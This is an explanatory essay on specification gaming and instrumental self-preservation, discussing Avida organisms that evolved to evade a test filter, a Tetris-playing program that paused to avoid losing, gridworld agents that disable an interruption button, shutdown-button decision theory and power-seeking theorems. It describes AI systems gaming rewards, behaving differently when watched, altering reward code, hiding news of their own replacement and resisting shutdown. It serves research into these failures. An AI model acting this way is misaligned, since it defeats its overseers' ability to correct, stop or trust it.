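In the earlier versions, Ofria had measured each mutant once, outside the population, to predict how fast it would replicate within it. Organisms spread if they replicated more slowly in the test than in the population. Once he tracked replication rates along each lineage, one lucky measurement was no longer enough to save an organism that performed a task half the time, because its extra speed would show up in its own replication or that of its descendants. It could avoid elimination only by replicating no faster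 than its ancestors, which was all Ofria had wanted.

Later work at Michigan State suggests why his filter was so hard to get right. Covert also tested newborn organisms and blocked certain kinds of mutation, though mainly harmful or neutral ones. He either restored the parent's code or replaced the mutation with one of a permitted kind, rather than killing the mutant. Both methods had side effects. Restoring the code reduced the new variation entering the population, while replacing the mutation increased the share of all the other kinds, including lethal ones. Covert used several versions of each treatment, with 50 populations apiece, so that each version could make up for weaknesses in the others. He warned that blocking whole classes of mutation in digital organisms "can trigger unanticipated responses".

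Even so, a filter against harmful mutations works in the same direction as natural selection. A mutant that passes because it looks better in the test than it is will copy itself slowly in the population and tend to die out. Ofria's filter worked against selection, so any mutant that passed because it looked worse than it was had an advantage over every organism it competed with. A single gap in the test was therefore enough to bring replication rates back up.

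### Two accounts from one researcher

Both accounts of the episode come from Ofria, who was Zimmer's source in 2005 and a co-author of the later collection, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They agree on the filter, the organisms' initial success in getting past it, and the clue provided by the input numbers, but they differ on several other points.

The most important difference between the two accounts is what the organisms stopped doing during the test. If they only "stopped processing numbers", as Zimmer wrote, they lost their extra processor time, copied themselves at the ordinary rate and passed, like the organisms in the third row of the first table. If they stopped replicating, as in the collection, they belong in the fourth row. Zimmer may have given only part of the story, since an organism that halts completely also stops processing numbers. Ofria's phrase "play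 dead", which appears in both accounts, better describes an organism that has stopped copying itself than one that has only stopped processing numbers. The collection is also more detailed and lists Ofria as an author. These are reasons to prefer its version, though it appeared 13 years after Zimmer's.

The accounts also give different reasons for the experiment. Zimmer wrote that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. In the collection, stopping adaptation was a way to study robustness.

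Zimmer's version ends after the discovery that organisms could recognise the test. It leaves out the random inputs, the part-time tasks and the final fix, and it quotes Ofria as saying that he could control everything in Avida "except I can't get them to stop adapting". In the collection's version, he does get them to stop replicating faster. Perhaps he found the solution only after talking to Zimmer, or perhaps Zimmer left it out because it did not suit a magazine article about the inventiveness of evolution.

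The date is also uncertain. Zimmer wrote that the episode happened "not long ago", and a classroom handout from TeachEngineering links to his article as *Discover*'s cover story for February 2005. The collection connects the episode with research published in 2001. Ofria may therefore have run the experiment as early as about 2000 or as late as about 2004.

### What nobody reported

Lehman and colleagues published a revised version of the collection in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. It tells the Avida story in almost the same words as the 2018 preprint, with the same four stages and the same example of a 50 percent chance, and it adds no data. (Its reference list also dates the 2001 paper to 2011, which can mislead anyone trying to work out when the episode happened.)

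Ofria's filter probably belonged to a different experiment from the one in the 2001 paper, though in the same line of work. The paper's abstract does not mention a filter on faster mutants, and its main result depended on pairs of organisms whose replication rates differed greatly, which a filter that held rates constant would have prevented. Covert remarked in 2010 that there had been no extensive research on disabling entire classes of mutations, which suggests that the experiment with the filter had not led to a substantial publication of its own by then.

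Neither first-hand account gives the number of populations Ofria ran or the number that evolved to halt. There are no graphs of replication rates, so readers cannot judge how long the rates stayed level, how steeply they then rose, or how well the final fix held. No one published the genome of an organism that recognised the test. By contrast, when the Avida team studied the evolution of EQU, they reported that it evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and that it never evolved without rewards for simpler tasks. Figures like these let readers tell whether a result is typical and what it depends on.

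The gaps are not surprising. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Ofria was trying to study something else, and he saw a population that got round his filter as an obstacle.

A fuller report would have been possible, because Avida can trace every mutation from the first ancestor to the dominant organism at the end of an experiment. A researcher could have found the mutations that made an organism's copying depend on its inputs and tested them one at a time. Avida is also freely available, so someone could build a similar filter with fixed test inputs and count how many populations evolve to get past it. That would show how readily the behaviour evolves, but not what Ofria's own organisms did in the test. To find that out, someone would have to run one of their genomes on the original inputs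 and see whether it stopped copying or only skipped the task.

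## Specification gaming and whether the two cases fit it

Playfun's paused game probably counted as progress by the program's own measure, and Ofria's organisms passed his test, but neither Playfun's creator nor Ofria got the result he wanted. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind call this kind of mismatch specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose.

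One example of specification gaming is a robot arm that researchers wanted to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is well off the ground when the block sits on top of another. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which also raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learners, each with two scoring functions. The agent observes its reward, R, but not the performance function, R*, which scores what the researchers want. In these terms, specification gaming is behaviour with a high R and a low R*. Designers seldom write R* down outside a test world, so for the Tetris and Avida cases we have to infer it from what Murphy and Ofria wrote about their aims.

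### Bugs, bad transfer and plain failure

An ordinary bug is a mistake in code that makes a program do something its author didn't intend. For example, playfun stored the results of simulations to avoid repeating them, but because of a mistake in how it compared entries, it never found a stored result. This bug slowed playfun down but gave it no way to score better.

Some bugs let a system score better. When the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, because his simulator made errors that built up during fast motion. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases as "unintended debugging", separate from misspecified fitness functions. Krakovna's article counts them as specification gaming, because the designer wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound, and such assumptions are part of the task specification.

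A system can also learn behaviour that transfers badly to new conditions, even when the designer's measure is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but its reward became increasingly negative, whereas an agent gaming its reward would have gained points.

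The same agent also simply failed when the researchers turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Krakovna had already limited specification gaming to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are just poor, in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced her list of cases. She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague".

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an incomplete one, which fits more than one goal. The two can combine, as in an experiment it cites where AI systems learned to exploit small loopholes, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and then occasionally altered the code that calculated their reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal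 misspecification" instead and says that the flawed goal can come from a user as well as a developer.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) turned the definition into a test with two conditions. An action games the specification if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They applied the test to language models after training, whereas much of the earlier work studied what systems learn to exploit during training. The test suits playfun, which chose its moves by search and had no training phase of the usual kind.

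### Testing the Tetris pause

The measure in Tetris was the set of weighted memory orderings that learnfun had inferred, and playfun did well when values in memory rose according to those orderings. Murphy wanted the program to play well, and he hoped it would generalise a person's idea of progress and find new ways to achieve it. If his explanation of the *Bubble Bobble* pauses also holds for Tetris, the counters in memory kept rising while the game was paused, and the pause was specification gaming.

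Krakovna's article uses "specification" broadly enough to include measures that a program learns from people, so the term can cover the measure that Murphy's program inferred from a recording. In one of the article's examples, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled them into thinking it had succeeded. Murphy did not know exactly what was in his program's measure. He avoided checking which orderings for *Super Mario Bros.* included the score, so that he would not be tempted to tune the method to one game. But he specified one important part of the measure himself, the assumption that winning always means some value going up.

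Learnfun's mistake resembles goal misgeneralisation. The score and the clock both rise while a person plays Tetris, so the recording fits "raise the score" and "let time pass" equally well, which explains how Learnfun produced the wrong measure. The specification gaming came afterwards, when Playfun competently optimised that measure.

Better prediction would not have helped Playfun, because its emulator already predicted the game exactly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a system plans using a biased measure of reward, improving its model of the world can lead to worse results, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

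Someone could still defend the pause as a sensible response to a lost position, since the next piece was going to end the game and pausing lost no points. Murphy joked that "the only winning move is not to play". Krakovna and her colleagues also concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from welcome ingenuity. Their example of ingenuity is Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol.

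Playfun also produced welcome surprises. *Super Mario Bros.* has a bug that lets Mario "stomp" on an enemy above him if he is moving downwards. Playfun exploited this to get an extra bounce, which carried Mario up to a platform he would otherwise have missed. Murphy was delighted, and the trick served his purpose because it got Mario further through the level.

The Tetris pause made no such progress, and playfun's scoring rule suggests that avoiding the loss was not enough to produce the pause. Suppose the clock is removed from the invented example in the earlier account of the pause, so that only the game score counts. Pausing then rates 0 because the game score stays the same. Dropping the last piece also rates 0 because playfun ignores decreases in the measure when it chooses a move, so the program would rate the two moves equally. A player who paused to avoid losing would have the same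 reason to pause with or without a running clock.

The defence is right that the pause itself spoiled very little, because playfun had already ruined the game by stacking the blocks badly. Murphy suspected that the points for landed pieces caused the bad stacking, but he did not test this. If he was right, the stacking was also specification gaming, and it did more damage than the pause; otherwise, it was just a failure to play well.

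### Testing the Avida organisms

Avida has no explicit fitness function, so copying faster was not in itself specification gaming, even though Lehman and colleagues file Ofria's story under "misspecified fitness functions". Ofria's removal rule, however, was a specification, meant to keep replication rates level. The organisms that halted complied with the rule as written, but replication rates in the population still rose.

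The Avida case differs from usual specification gaming, in which the search optimises a flawed measure. When Sims bred simulated land creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, he hoped for limbs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over. In Avida, competition for space and processor time favoured faster copying, and Ofria's rule only set a limit on it.

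Systems can also game limits. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. To prevent runaway computation, researchers limited the processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that used no processor time because they slept forever.

The Avida case is therefore specification gaming, although "misspecified fitness function" describes it only loosely. Krakovna's article includes the choice of training environment in the specification, and says that designers' mistaken assumptions often concern details that never occurred to them. The unchanging test inputs were probably such a detail. The case fits the two conditions that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set less neatly, because Ofria's test was pass or fail, and no organism could score highly on it unless passing counts as a high score.

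Lehman and colleagues compare the case to an experiment in which simulated agents were supposed to learn to tell food from poison. The researchers had accidentally alternated the two, so the agents evolved to eat every other item, regardless of what it was. Randomising the order solved the problem.

Ofria's switch to random inputs was less successful, because organisms that performed tasks part of the time still passed the test. They could not tell whether they were in the test or the population, but they complied with his rule while defeating its purpose, so the gaming in Avida didn't depend on recognising the test.

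*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a close parallel to the Avida organisms that did recognise the test environment. In one of its worlds, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell when. Stepping on a certain square is punished only when the supervisor is there, so the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid the square at other times. Leike and colleagues want the agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and they class the task as a specification problem. They compare it to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

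### Why one act can be both

Whether behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If Murphy had wanted to keep a game of Tetris from ending for as long as possible, pausing would have been an excellent solution rather than gaming, even though playfun would have run the same code and pressed the same button. Murphy also tried playfun on *Color a Dinosaur*, a children's game. He wrote that any possible colouring in it is right, which means that none could count as specification gaming.

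Whether playfun was preserving itself depends on what the pause kept running and whether that played any part in the choice to pause. Neither depends on what Murphy wanted, so calling the pause specification gaming doesn't rule out self-preservation. The same is true of the halting in Avida.

Another world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how one act could be both. An agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and loses a point for every step of an episode that can last up to 100 steps. On the way there is a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes it for the rest of the episode. It can disable the interruption by making a detour to press a button. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour makes it 15. The average rewards are then:

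direct route = ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (−100) = −30

route with the button = 50 − 15 = 35

The agent gets more reward by pressing the button, but the researchers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so pressing it is specification gaming. If the agent presses the button because it can't reach the goal while frozen, this is also instrumental self-preservation, at least within the miniature world. Being frozen represents shutdown in that world, although the software keeps running.

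Specification gaming and self-preservation can occur separately. Suppose a warehouse robot's owner rewards it for the number of parcels it scans. If it scans the same parcel repeatedly, it is gaming the count, but it may still stop when somebody switches it off. If it breaks off work to recharge because it can't scan anything with a flat battery, it is preserving itself for the sake of its task. That isn't gaming, because the owner wants it to recharge.

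Self-preservation can also be unwelcome without being gaming. Suppose the owner gives the robot full marks for switching off on request, but the robot resists because of a habit it learned under other conditions. It loses marks by resisting, so it is not gaming the measure. This would be closer to goal misgeneralisation.

A bad measure may even lead to self-preservation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that AI systems with misaligned goals would take power away from people, and lists a badly specified reward as one possible source of such goals. A system that acquired a goal this way could have a reason to keep itself running, because shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal.

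One of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests for specification gaming in current models may also detect self-preservation. A language model acts as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. In one version, a colleague's message suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. In the other, the message suggests replacing a different assistant, which the user has for the messaging service Slack. The researchers measure gaming by how much more often the model hides the message about its own replacement, reasoning that a model that cares about high ratings would hide evidence of a better rival. A model that wanted to stay in use would hide it too, so the difference between the two rates cannot distinguish between these motives.

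## Instrumental self-preservation and what would show it

To separate the possible motives in the email-assistant test, we need a clear account of what would count as a system preserving itself for the sake of something else. The usual account comes from two papers older than today's language models.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of them is self-protection. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a system whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it plays no chess while it is off. Bostrom (2012) made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted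 that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has a goal about the future.
2. Its continued running helps to achieve that goal.
3. Its choices are sensitive to that fact.
4. So it tends to prevent its own ending.

Omohundro's argument doesn't assume a fear of death or a love of life. He wrote that audiences had accused him of anthropomorphism, or told him that his point applied only to evolved creatures, but the argument requires only that a system have a goal and a way of acting on it.

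Some critics deny that programs have goals at all. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, says that no AI technique then available produced systems that have goals exactly as people do. It accepts that designers may still find it useful to talk as if an algorithm had goals, which Daniel Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), replies that acting as if is enough. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, and a machine that acted in the same way as if it wanted to stay on would be just as hard to switch off. This is a good answer if the concern is whether people could switch a machine off. But an observer can describe almost anything as if it wanted what it happens to bring about, so the reply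 also needs a test for when such a description is justified.

Bostrom's argument also requires a goal that extends some way into the future, because a program whose goal covers only its next move gains nothing from another hour of running. And the goal may not be the one the designer had in mind. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a chess robot with a memory register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as big as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Such a robot might still have a reason to stay on, but that reason would be unrelated to chess.

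The premise that continuing to run helps a system achieve its goal is often false. Suppose a chess robot has a 60 percent chance of winning a tournament if it stays on and no chance if it is switched off. Staying on raises its chance by 60 percentage points. But if an identical spare robot would take its place, the chance of winning is 60 percent either way, and staying on adds nothing. Bostrom conceded that preserving one particular copy of a program need not be important, because software can make exact copies of itself. Omohundro acknowledged that a system could have a goal such as turning itself off, though he called such goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

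That dismissal seems too quick, since people do build machines that are meant to destroy themselves. In a discussion on Human Progress's newsletter, one reader asked where the instinct for self-preservation would be in such a drone. Another answered that the drone preserves itself until it reaches its target, because it can't do its job if it explodes on the way. So a system has a reason to survive only as long as it is needed to achieve its goal.

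The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on "fit", and finds that neither kind supports the dangerous version of the thesis. However, he is addressing a claim about arbitrary goals. For a single system with a known goal, it may be enough to compare how well things go with and without the system, as with the two chess robots.

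Even when survival would help a system reach its goal, the system may not try to survive. Bostrom argued that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and concluded that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, treats these as separate claims. For example, MuZero may well need to stay on to win a game, but that has no effect on the moves it makes. Thornley writes, with some confidence, that MuZero does not know people could shut it down and has no way to stop them.

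Bostrom answered that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. Omohundro, too, assumed a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". The argument therefore applies to powerful systems but not to weak ones. For an old or simple program, someone has to examine how it works to find out whether its ending affects what it does.

The conclusion can fail even when all three premises hold, because a reason to stay on can be outweighed or cancelled. Thornley studies an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone and a 10 percent chance if it interferes. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, then:

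leave the button alone = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

interfere = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

An agent that maximises expected value will interfere. If a designer makes shutting down worth 10 as well, both choices come to 10 and the agent has no reason to touch the button. But a small change can upset this balance. If carrying on becomes worth 10.1, leaving the button alone is worth 10.05 and interfering is worth 10.09, so the agent interferes.

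Thornley proves more general results under stated conditions. Agents that have a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Patient agents will also accept a worse result now to influence the button later. He presents the theorems as a guide to what a designer would have to change, so they support a tendency to interfere with the button but don't show that it is inevitable.

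A last objection comes from *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which argues that rational agents have no general reason to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. This argument might be extended to shutdown, since a machine that is off has no goals to fail at. But the machine chooses while it is still on, and can use the goal it has then to compare shutting down with staying on. The extension works only if that comparison is improper, and a machine could make it even if it were.

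### Four chess robots

Imagine four chess robots, each of which moves its arm in the way when somebody reaches for its off switch.

One of them plans ahead, and its plans take the switch into account. It has a tournament to win and calculates that it can't win while it is off, so it blocks the hand reaching for the switch. It preserves itself only as a means to winning, so it has no reason to block anyone once the tournament is over.

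Another robot blocks the hand whether or not there is a tournament, because its designer gave it the goal of staying on as an end in itself. Bostrom noted that agents with human-like motives often seem to value their own survival in this way, but that artificial agents need not.

The robot next to it learned the movement in practice sessions. A session ended when somebody touched the switch, and the robot earned a point for every second it lasted, so training strengthened anything that kept the session going. The switch was disconnected during practice, so the robot stayed on and began the next session. It was therefore rewarded for prolonging a session, which is easy to mistake for being rewarded for surviving.

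The last robot's behavior came from selection for survival, without any learning. Its makers built a thousand robots whose arms moved at random, scrapped each one that somebody managed to switch off, and copied the rest. After a few rounds, most of the remaining robots had an arm that happened to swing across the switch. This process requires only that the movement passes from one robot to its copies and that robots without it tend to disappear. The robots don't need a goal or any information about what the switch does.

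Selection for survival and a motive to survive can occur together. Evolution selected animals for survival, and at least one species now values survival for its own sake. Bostrom thought it wouldn't be surprising if an evolved alien had motives related to injury and predators. But selection for a trait doesn't show that its carriers have the matching motive, just as the robot's swinging arm doesn't show that the robot wants to stay on.

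### A theorem about endings

Omohundro wrote that his argument applies to almost any simple goal, and Bostrom wrote that it applies to a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make such claims precise using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chances of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave.

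In a small example, an agent starts in a hallway with two doors. One leads to the ending, a terminal state. The other leads to a landing, from which the agent can enter any of three rooms and stay for good. At every step the agent gets the reward of the place where it is, including the ending. Each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees them all before it moves.

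A perfectly patient agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. It will go to whichever of the four lasting places (the ending and the three rooms) has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids the ending in three quarters of cases. With 99 rooms, it would avoid the ending in 99 cases out of 100.

Patience matters because the agent has to cross the landing first. Let γ be the weight that the agent gives to each step compared with the one before, from 0 (only the next step counts) to 1 (every step counts equally). The ending pays e at every step. Measured in the same per-step terms, the other door is worth:

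(1 − γ) × the landing's reward + γ × the best room's reward

The landing's reward averages ½, and the best of three draws averages ¾. Since e is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it beats some value c is 1 − c. Averaging over the draws gives:

chance that the ending is the better choice = 1 − (½(1 − γ) + ¾γ) = ½ − ¼γ

An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore picks the ending half the time. At γ = 0.5 the figure is 37.5 percent, and it falls to 25 percent as the agent becomes fully patient. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the reward an optimal agent could go on to get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Here that average is ¾ on the landing and ½ at the ending.

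The theorem does not need random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four lasting places in 24 ways. The 10 lands on the ending in six of these, so a patient agent avoids the ending in the other 18. "Most reward functions" in the paper refers to this kind of count. The general result is weaker than three quarters. Among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the other lasting states over the ending as favour the ending over them, and with enough lasting states, strictly more do for some reward functions.

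These results assume that the agent behaves optimally and that the environment has a finite number of states. The results about endings also assume that the agent is perfectly patient. Turner and colleagues warn that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They add that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

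The model also assigns the ending its own reward, as it does every other place. A patient agent will go straight to the ending if it loses a point for each step in a room and nothing at the ending, but it will never go there if it gains a point for each step in a room instead. The theorem can be used to count the rearrangements of either scheme, but not to predict which scheme a designer will pick. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to choose a good reward, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

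A terminal state in this model need not be a shutdown. In one of the paper's examples, Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost, and the terminal state is "game over". Under most reward functions, a patient agent does better by avoiding the ghost, because staying alive lets it reach many more lasting states. This result is about Pac-Man, and it would apply to the program that controls him only if the model included the program's own shutdown as a state that the program's actions could affect.

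In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study the question, imagining an AI called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. He found that instrumental rationality biases Sia towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom had suggested, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that open up more choices later. Self-preservation as such is not among these biases. In an online exchange about his draft, Gallow explained that the last two biases can conflict, because a path with more choices may also be less predictable, and that he had no idea which would be stronger in the case a commenter had raised.

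Shutdown could be a case of this sort, since it closes off later choices but leaves little to chance. In the example with the rooms, suppose a spinning door on the landing sends the agent into a room at random instead of letting it choose. To a patient agent, continuing is now worth the average of the three rooms instead of the best. The ending beats that average half the time, so the agent no longer tends to avoid it, even though there are still three rooms beyond the landing. In this model, an agent avoids its ending because it can choose something better, and having more places to end up is not enough.

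Gallow told critics that his account of rationality was the standard one. He thought anyone who wanted to object should challenge how he distributed probabilities over Sia's desires, and then say which distribution they would use instead. Turner and colleagues face much the same question when they weight every rearrangement equally. Nobody has to settle it to judge a particular program, because the program's goal, or whatever serves as one, can be examined directly.

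### The causal test of agency

Inspecting a program doesn't always reveal whether it has a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require guessing at its motives. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a valve, but it isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

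Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

go right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent

go left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30 percent

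If the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left, the figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, provided it can learn about the change, for example through repeated trials. Going the wrong way the first time the cheese is moved is only weak evidence of what the mouse is after.

Kenton and colleagues also use the test to separate means from ends. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. An experimenter could do the same with a machine's survival, by arranging things so that staying on makes no difference to how well the machine's goal is achieved. If the machine still resists shutdown after having a chance to learn this, the resistance isn't just a means to that goal.

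Whether something counts as an agent depends on what is included in the system. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning. A policy that no longer changes after training generally fails the test, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

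*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but objects that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a "mechanism variable", though their test relies on such variables. They stand for rules such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse decides. The mouse counts as an agent in a model that includes them but not in one that leaves them out, even though the two models describe essentially the same situation. The paper also objects that some variables must already represent what the agent values, and that the method is too theoretical to apply in practice.

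The complaint about mechanism variables is serious for anyone who wants to detect agents automatically, but it matters less when the question is only what a system would have done if its actions had had different effects. Kenton and colleagues expected their methods to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as they are in software. A researcher can change the effects of an action in a small program, run the program again and see whether it acts differently.

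### Five questions for any case

The argument, the four robots and the causal test suggest five questions to ask whenever a machine appears to have saved itself.

1. What would have ended? It may have been a game, a training session, one copy of a program or the whole system. The robot that learned in practice sessions had only ever prolonged a session, and it stayed on whether it succeeded or failed. If the thing that would have ended is not the acting system, its behaviour might still be a means to something, but the system was not preserving itself.

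2. Is that ending reflected in the process that chose the behaviour? A planner might predict what would happen after its own shutdown, or use a measure that the shutdown would lower. Training or selection might have favoured whatever avoided the ending. It is worth recording which of these applies, because the scrapping of robots can explain why an arm swings over a switch even though nothing in the surviving robot represents the switch. If the ending made no difference to any such process, the system survived by luck, much as the rock blocks the pipe.

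3. Does the behaviour stop when the ending is harmless to the goal? An experimenter could bring in a spare robot to finish the tournament, and make sure that the first robot can find this out. A robot that protects itself only in order to win should then let the hand reach the switch. One that values staying on will keep blocking it, and so will one whose arm swings out of habit, which means that continued resistance counts against self-preservation as a means without showing what the alternative is.

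4. Does the system accept its ending when that serves the goal? Suppose two robots play for the same team and share one power supply, and the team's chances improve if the weaker player switches off for good. If the weaker robot's goal is for the team to win, it should press its own switch. This is a harder test than standing aside for a spare, because a robot that had merely become indifferent to the switch might do nothing.

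5. Does it find other means when the first is blocked? Somebody could tie down the robot's arm. A planner might then roll out of reach or offer a draw to finish the game early, whereas a robot that has only the habit of swinging its arm will strain against the rope. Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat barriers as problems to solve. A robot that values staying on for itself would look for another way too, so this question can't separate it from one that wants to win the tournament. The test is also fair only if another way exists and the robot is capable of finding it, and a robot with one arm and no wheels may have nothing else to try.

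## Whether either system was preserving itself

Playfun did much of what the argument for instrumental self-preservation requires. It had a measure to increase, simulated what would happen if the last Tetris piece landed, and presumably paused because pausing scored higher. Nobody had trained it to avoid losing. In *Bubble Bobble*, the dinosaur sat out a hopeless position and then killed three monsters, so the pause looked like a deliberate attempt to play for time.

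### What the pause kept going

Playfun would have kept pressing buttons after the last piece ended the game of Tetris. The main loop that Murphy printed has no exit, so after a game over the program would choose inputs for the next ten frames, as it does from any other state of the console. It had already started one game from the title screen on its own, and could presumably have started another.

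Before playfun paused the Tetris game, it had already lost many times in the emulator, which played out the loss whenever playfun tested dropping the last piece. Playfun kept running after each of these losses, so the end of the game did not shut it down.

Tetris has only blocks, with no character that could count as playfun's "self". In *Bubble Bobble*, that self could arguably be the character playfun controlled, since people say "I died" when Mario falls into a pit.

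Playfun's choices did not depend on whether it would keep running. It scored every possible future using only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, none of which recorded whether playfun was running on Murphy's computer. To apply the causal test of agency, suppose Murphy had set his computer to terminate playfun as soon as it pressed START in the real game. The emulator would still have shown a paused game with its counters rising, so playfun would have pressed START and been terminated.

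Something a little like this happened in the *Bubble Bobble* run. Murphy stopped it partly because playfun kept pausing, so the pausing brought the program's real shutdown closer.

A better argument for self-preservation is that playfun paused to gain time to search, which it can use only if it keeps running, but the prospect of finding a better plan added nothing to a pause's score. Murphy wrote that the pausing in *Bubble Bobble* suggests "it knows all the futures are bad and needs to search different ones". But playfun scored a pause by running its existing futures from the paused state, and these don't include any searching it would do later.

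A future can contain both a pause and a later START press, so playfun could test whether the change in timing would get the dinosaur past a monster. That might be a reason to pause briefly. The long pause helped by giving playfun more time to search, but playfun didn't choose it for that reason.

Playfun does much better on the other three questions if they are about the game instead of the program. It stopped protecting lives when losing one set it back only a little, as when Mario jumped into the pit and lost a screen's worth of progress. In *Hudson's Adventure Island*, its character bumped into rocks until his health was almost gone, and only then became careful. It also let the dinosaur die when that seemed to help, since dying was a quick way to reach the corner of the screen. And it found more than one way past an obstacle. Murphy saw Mario get past the enemies at a narrow overhang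 by waiting, kicking turtles to clear the way, and timing a jump so that he hit his head on the ceiling and landed on a turtle.

These examples come from watching the play, and most involve losing a life, not a whole game. But they suggest that playfun kept a character alive when that helped raise its numbers and let him die when it didn't. This is the same pattern as instrumental self-preservation, except that playfun, which did the planning, was preserving the character and not itself.

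The Tetris pause was therefore not self-preservation. The program's planning avoided a state with less to gain, much as a route planner avoids a dead-end street. This holds even if the counters don't explain the pause, because whatever made the lost game score badly was in the console's memory.

### An agent with an off switch in reach

Unlike Tetris, Leike and colleagues' warehouse world has something like an off switch, which the agent's actions can affect. The agent has to reach its goal through a narrow corridor that contains the interruption square. In the imagined scenario, people often need to stop the agent there so that it doesn't collide with other warehouse workers, who do not appear in the simulation.

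*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same world and says that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button that disables the interruption takes 12. Using these figures instead of the invented ones above, the direct route is worth 42 points without an interruption and −29 on average when interrupted runs are included, while the detour is worth 38.

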